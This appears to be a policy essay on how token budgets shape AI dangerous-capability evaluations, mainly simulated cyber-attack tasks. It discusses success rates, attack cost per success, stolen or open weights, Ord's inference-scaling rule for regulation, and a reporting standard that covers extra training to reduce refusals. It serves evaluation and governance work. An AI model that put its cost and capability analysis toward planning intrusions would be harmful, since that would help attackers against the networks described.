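AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives the results as 80% time horizons. A model with an 80% horizon of two hours has an 80% chance of success on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

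| | 2.5 million tokens per task | 50 million tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| One recent model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| The strongest models | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |

With 20 times the budget, the horizons were six or seven times as long. The trend among models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the higher budget, so the horizon doubled in about five-eighths of the time.

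The 14-hour estimate is rougher than the two-hour one. AISI had earlier explained that models succeeded so often without the 2.5-million cap that it couldn't calculate horizons. It kept the cap to compare models, and acknowledged that the cap led it to understate what they could do.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that all ten models they examined on 71 of these tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. Their test for this was lenient, though. They counted a model as improving if its score rose over the last doubling of the token budget at a rate of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase, or about 0.3 points for that doubling. With five runs per task, two extra successes among 355 runs would be enough. Some models may therefore have had little left to gain.

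Results on individual tasks are stronger evidence that the large budgets mattered. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

AISI also uses a longer exercise, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers seven models released up to February 2026, reports no plateau in performance as token budgets grew. McFadyen and colleagues later found that three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, the oldest probably because it had reached the limit of its ability and the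 newest, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, near the top of the scale.

Larger token budgets don't help on every benchmark. Exceeding the usual budgets added only about 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a software test, and on HealthBench, a medical one. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed on Cybench, another cyber benchmark, yet much larger budgets hardly improved its score. A model that reaches its token limit may be making no progress.

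### The case for the largest feasible budget

The main argument for running expensive tests is that the cost of reaching a given score falls quickly. On ARC-AGI-1, a newer model spent $0.52 per task to beat the score that o3-preview reached at $4,560 per task. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of benchmarks falls by a median factor of 73 each year. At that rate, matching the result of a $50,000 run would cost about $700 a year later. The estimate is very uncertain, since the paper's other ways of averaging the same data give yearly factors of 27 and 32,000.

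Much of the fall in cost comes from newer models, but an attacker can switch to those. An expensive test today can therefore indicate which capabilities many people will be able to afford later, even if they use a different model.

The other argument is that a developer may lose control of the weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can limit tokens, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. It can do none of this once someone steals the weights or the company publishes them. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) discusses a British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. It concludes that the ability to break into a weakly defended company network without human help is "no longer confined to a small set of closed models".

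### The case for realistic settings

Testing with a very large budget can make a model look more dangerous than it currently is. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) argues that "operational security is not a peak-capability exercise" and that testers should measure performance at a cost limit. This argument is mainly about which models are useful to security teams, who have to pay for every run. It applies less well to an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

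Attackers do have costs, however. Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI, proposes dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If every run used its full budget, the tokens needed per success would be:

2 million / 0.05 = 40 million

50 million / 0.30 ≈ 167 million

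The larger budget gives a much higher success rate, but each success costs about four times as much. An attacker with many possible targets might prefer the short runs, while one who needs to solve a particular hard problem might have to pay for the long ones. Repeating short runs won't help if each is too short to reach a solution.

Long attacks could also fail for reasons that a simulation leaves out. *Sovereign by necessity* cites Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which judges that current models' activity tends to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Defenders might stop a 100-million-token attack well before it finished.

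Testers can't find a model's true maximum. AISI reports that the latest models score still higher with more than 100 million tokens, and cites an Epoch AI test in which a model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software. Outside testers often can't run tests that large. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), they often share one connection with a usage cap, and bigger tests are becoming too expensive. Expense is less of an obstacle for AISI's short tasks, since 355 runs at $10 each would cost about $3,550.

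The right budget depends on who could run the model and for how long. For a model on a company's servers, testers can start from what a plausible attacker could spend before the next test and add a margin for falling prices. A model with published weights needs a much larger margin because nobody can recall the weights. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's Olympiad model, takes a position between the two sides in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*. He proposes plotting performance against computation and updating preparedness frameworks for "realistic high-compute use".

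### Ord's argument about inference and regulation

Inference budgets also affect which models regulators examine in the first place. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that extra inference could make a model below such a threshold as capable as one above it. He offers a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

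effective orders of magnitude = orders of training compute + 0.7 × orders of extra inference

A model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would perform like one trained with about 10^26.8, since 24 + (0.7 × 4) = 26.8. Ord thinks adding inference to the legal threshold would be difficult because the rule would then depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself.

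He also argued that expensive inference makes weights less attractive to steal, because the thief still has to pay to run them. In a revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Ord says only that expensive inference "somewhat" reduces the value of stolen weights. He adds that the risk may rise when a thief needs just a few tasks done, such as getting information about biological weapons, and can spend heavily on them. Dangerous-capability tests are largely about this kind of user, so the revision strengthens the case for testing at high budgets.

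Ord accepted that many methods stop improving after a certain amount of inference. As evidence that developers were overcoming this limit, he cited o3's results on ARC-AGI-1, where it used 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini. But that comparison is between different models, and o3-preview's higher setting used only 172 times as much computation as its lower one.

In his reply to Ord, Ruiloba Portilla uses benchmark results from many models to estimate that matching a model with ten times the training compute takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, or 25 times as much. Ord's rule implies nearly the same figure, 1/0.7, or about 1.43 orders of magnitude. In Ruiloba Portilla's own example, however, the two token counts are 111,300 and 1.6 million, a factor of only 14.

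The main disagreement is about how far this exchange can continue. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off in every period he studied, and that models with more training compute scored higher at any inference budget. He therefore doubts that a 10^24 model could perform like a 10^27 one, and concludes that training-compute thresholds remain useful if they allow for some gain from inference.

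Ord's evidence is stronger for exam questions than for long cyber tasks. Much of it comes from tests such as AIME, and his curves join the best scores of different models instead of following one model as its budget grows. AISI's curves follow individual models and were still rising at 50 million tokens. But they cover a much smaller range than Ord's 10,000-fold example, so they don't show that his rule holds that far.

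### A reporting standard

Reporting a score at several budgets would serve both sides. McFadyen and colleagues note that low budgets show what people with few resources could do, and high budgets what well-resourced ones could. A usable safety report would contain at least the following:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Score against budget | Success rates at several budgets, in tokens and in dollars at a stated date; the number of runs; the gain from the last doubling |
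| Selection rule | How many attempts and submissions the system made, how it chose among them, and whether it learned which were correct |
| Changes to the weights | The exact version tested, and any extra training for the task or to reduce refusals |
| Availability | Who could use these weights and settings on that date: the public, selected customers, company staff, or anyone who downloads the weights |

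With these details, a reader could tell whether a score describes the released model, a separate system, or what the weights can reach.

The selection rule needs particular care when users can't check answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeatedly and counted a question as solved if any submission was correct. Repeated submission added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when they didn't. An attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked, but someone asking for help with a dangerous experiment may not know which of ten answers is correct, so the 25.2-point gain would overstate the help that person could get.

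Testers can get the whole curve from one test at the highest budget by running each task to the limit and recording when the model first succeeds. If three of five runs succeed, after 3 million, 18 million and 41 million tokens, the success rate is zero at 2.5 million tokens, 20% at 10 million, 40% at 25 million and 60% at 50 million. This works only if the model isn't told its budget, as in the tests for *Beyond Success Rate*, because a model told it has 2.5 million tokens might work differently from the start.
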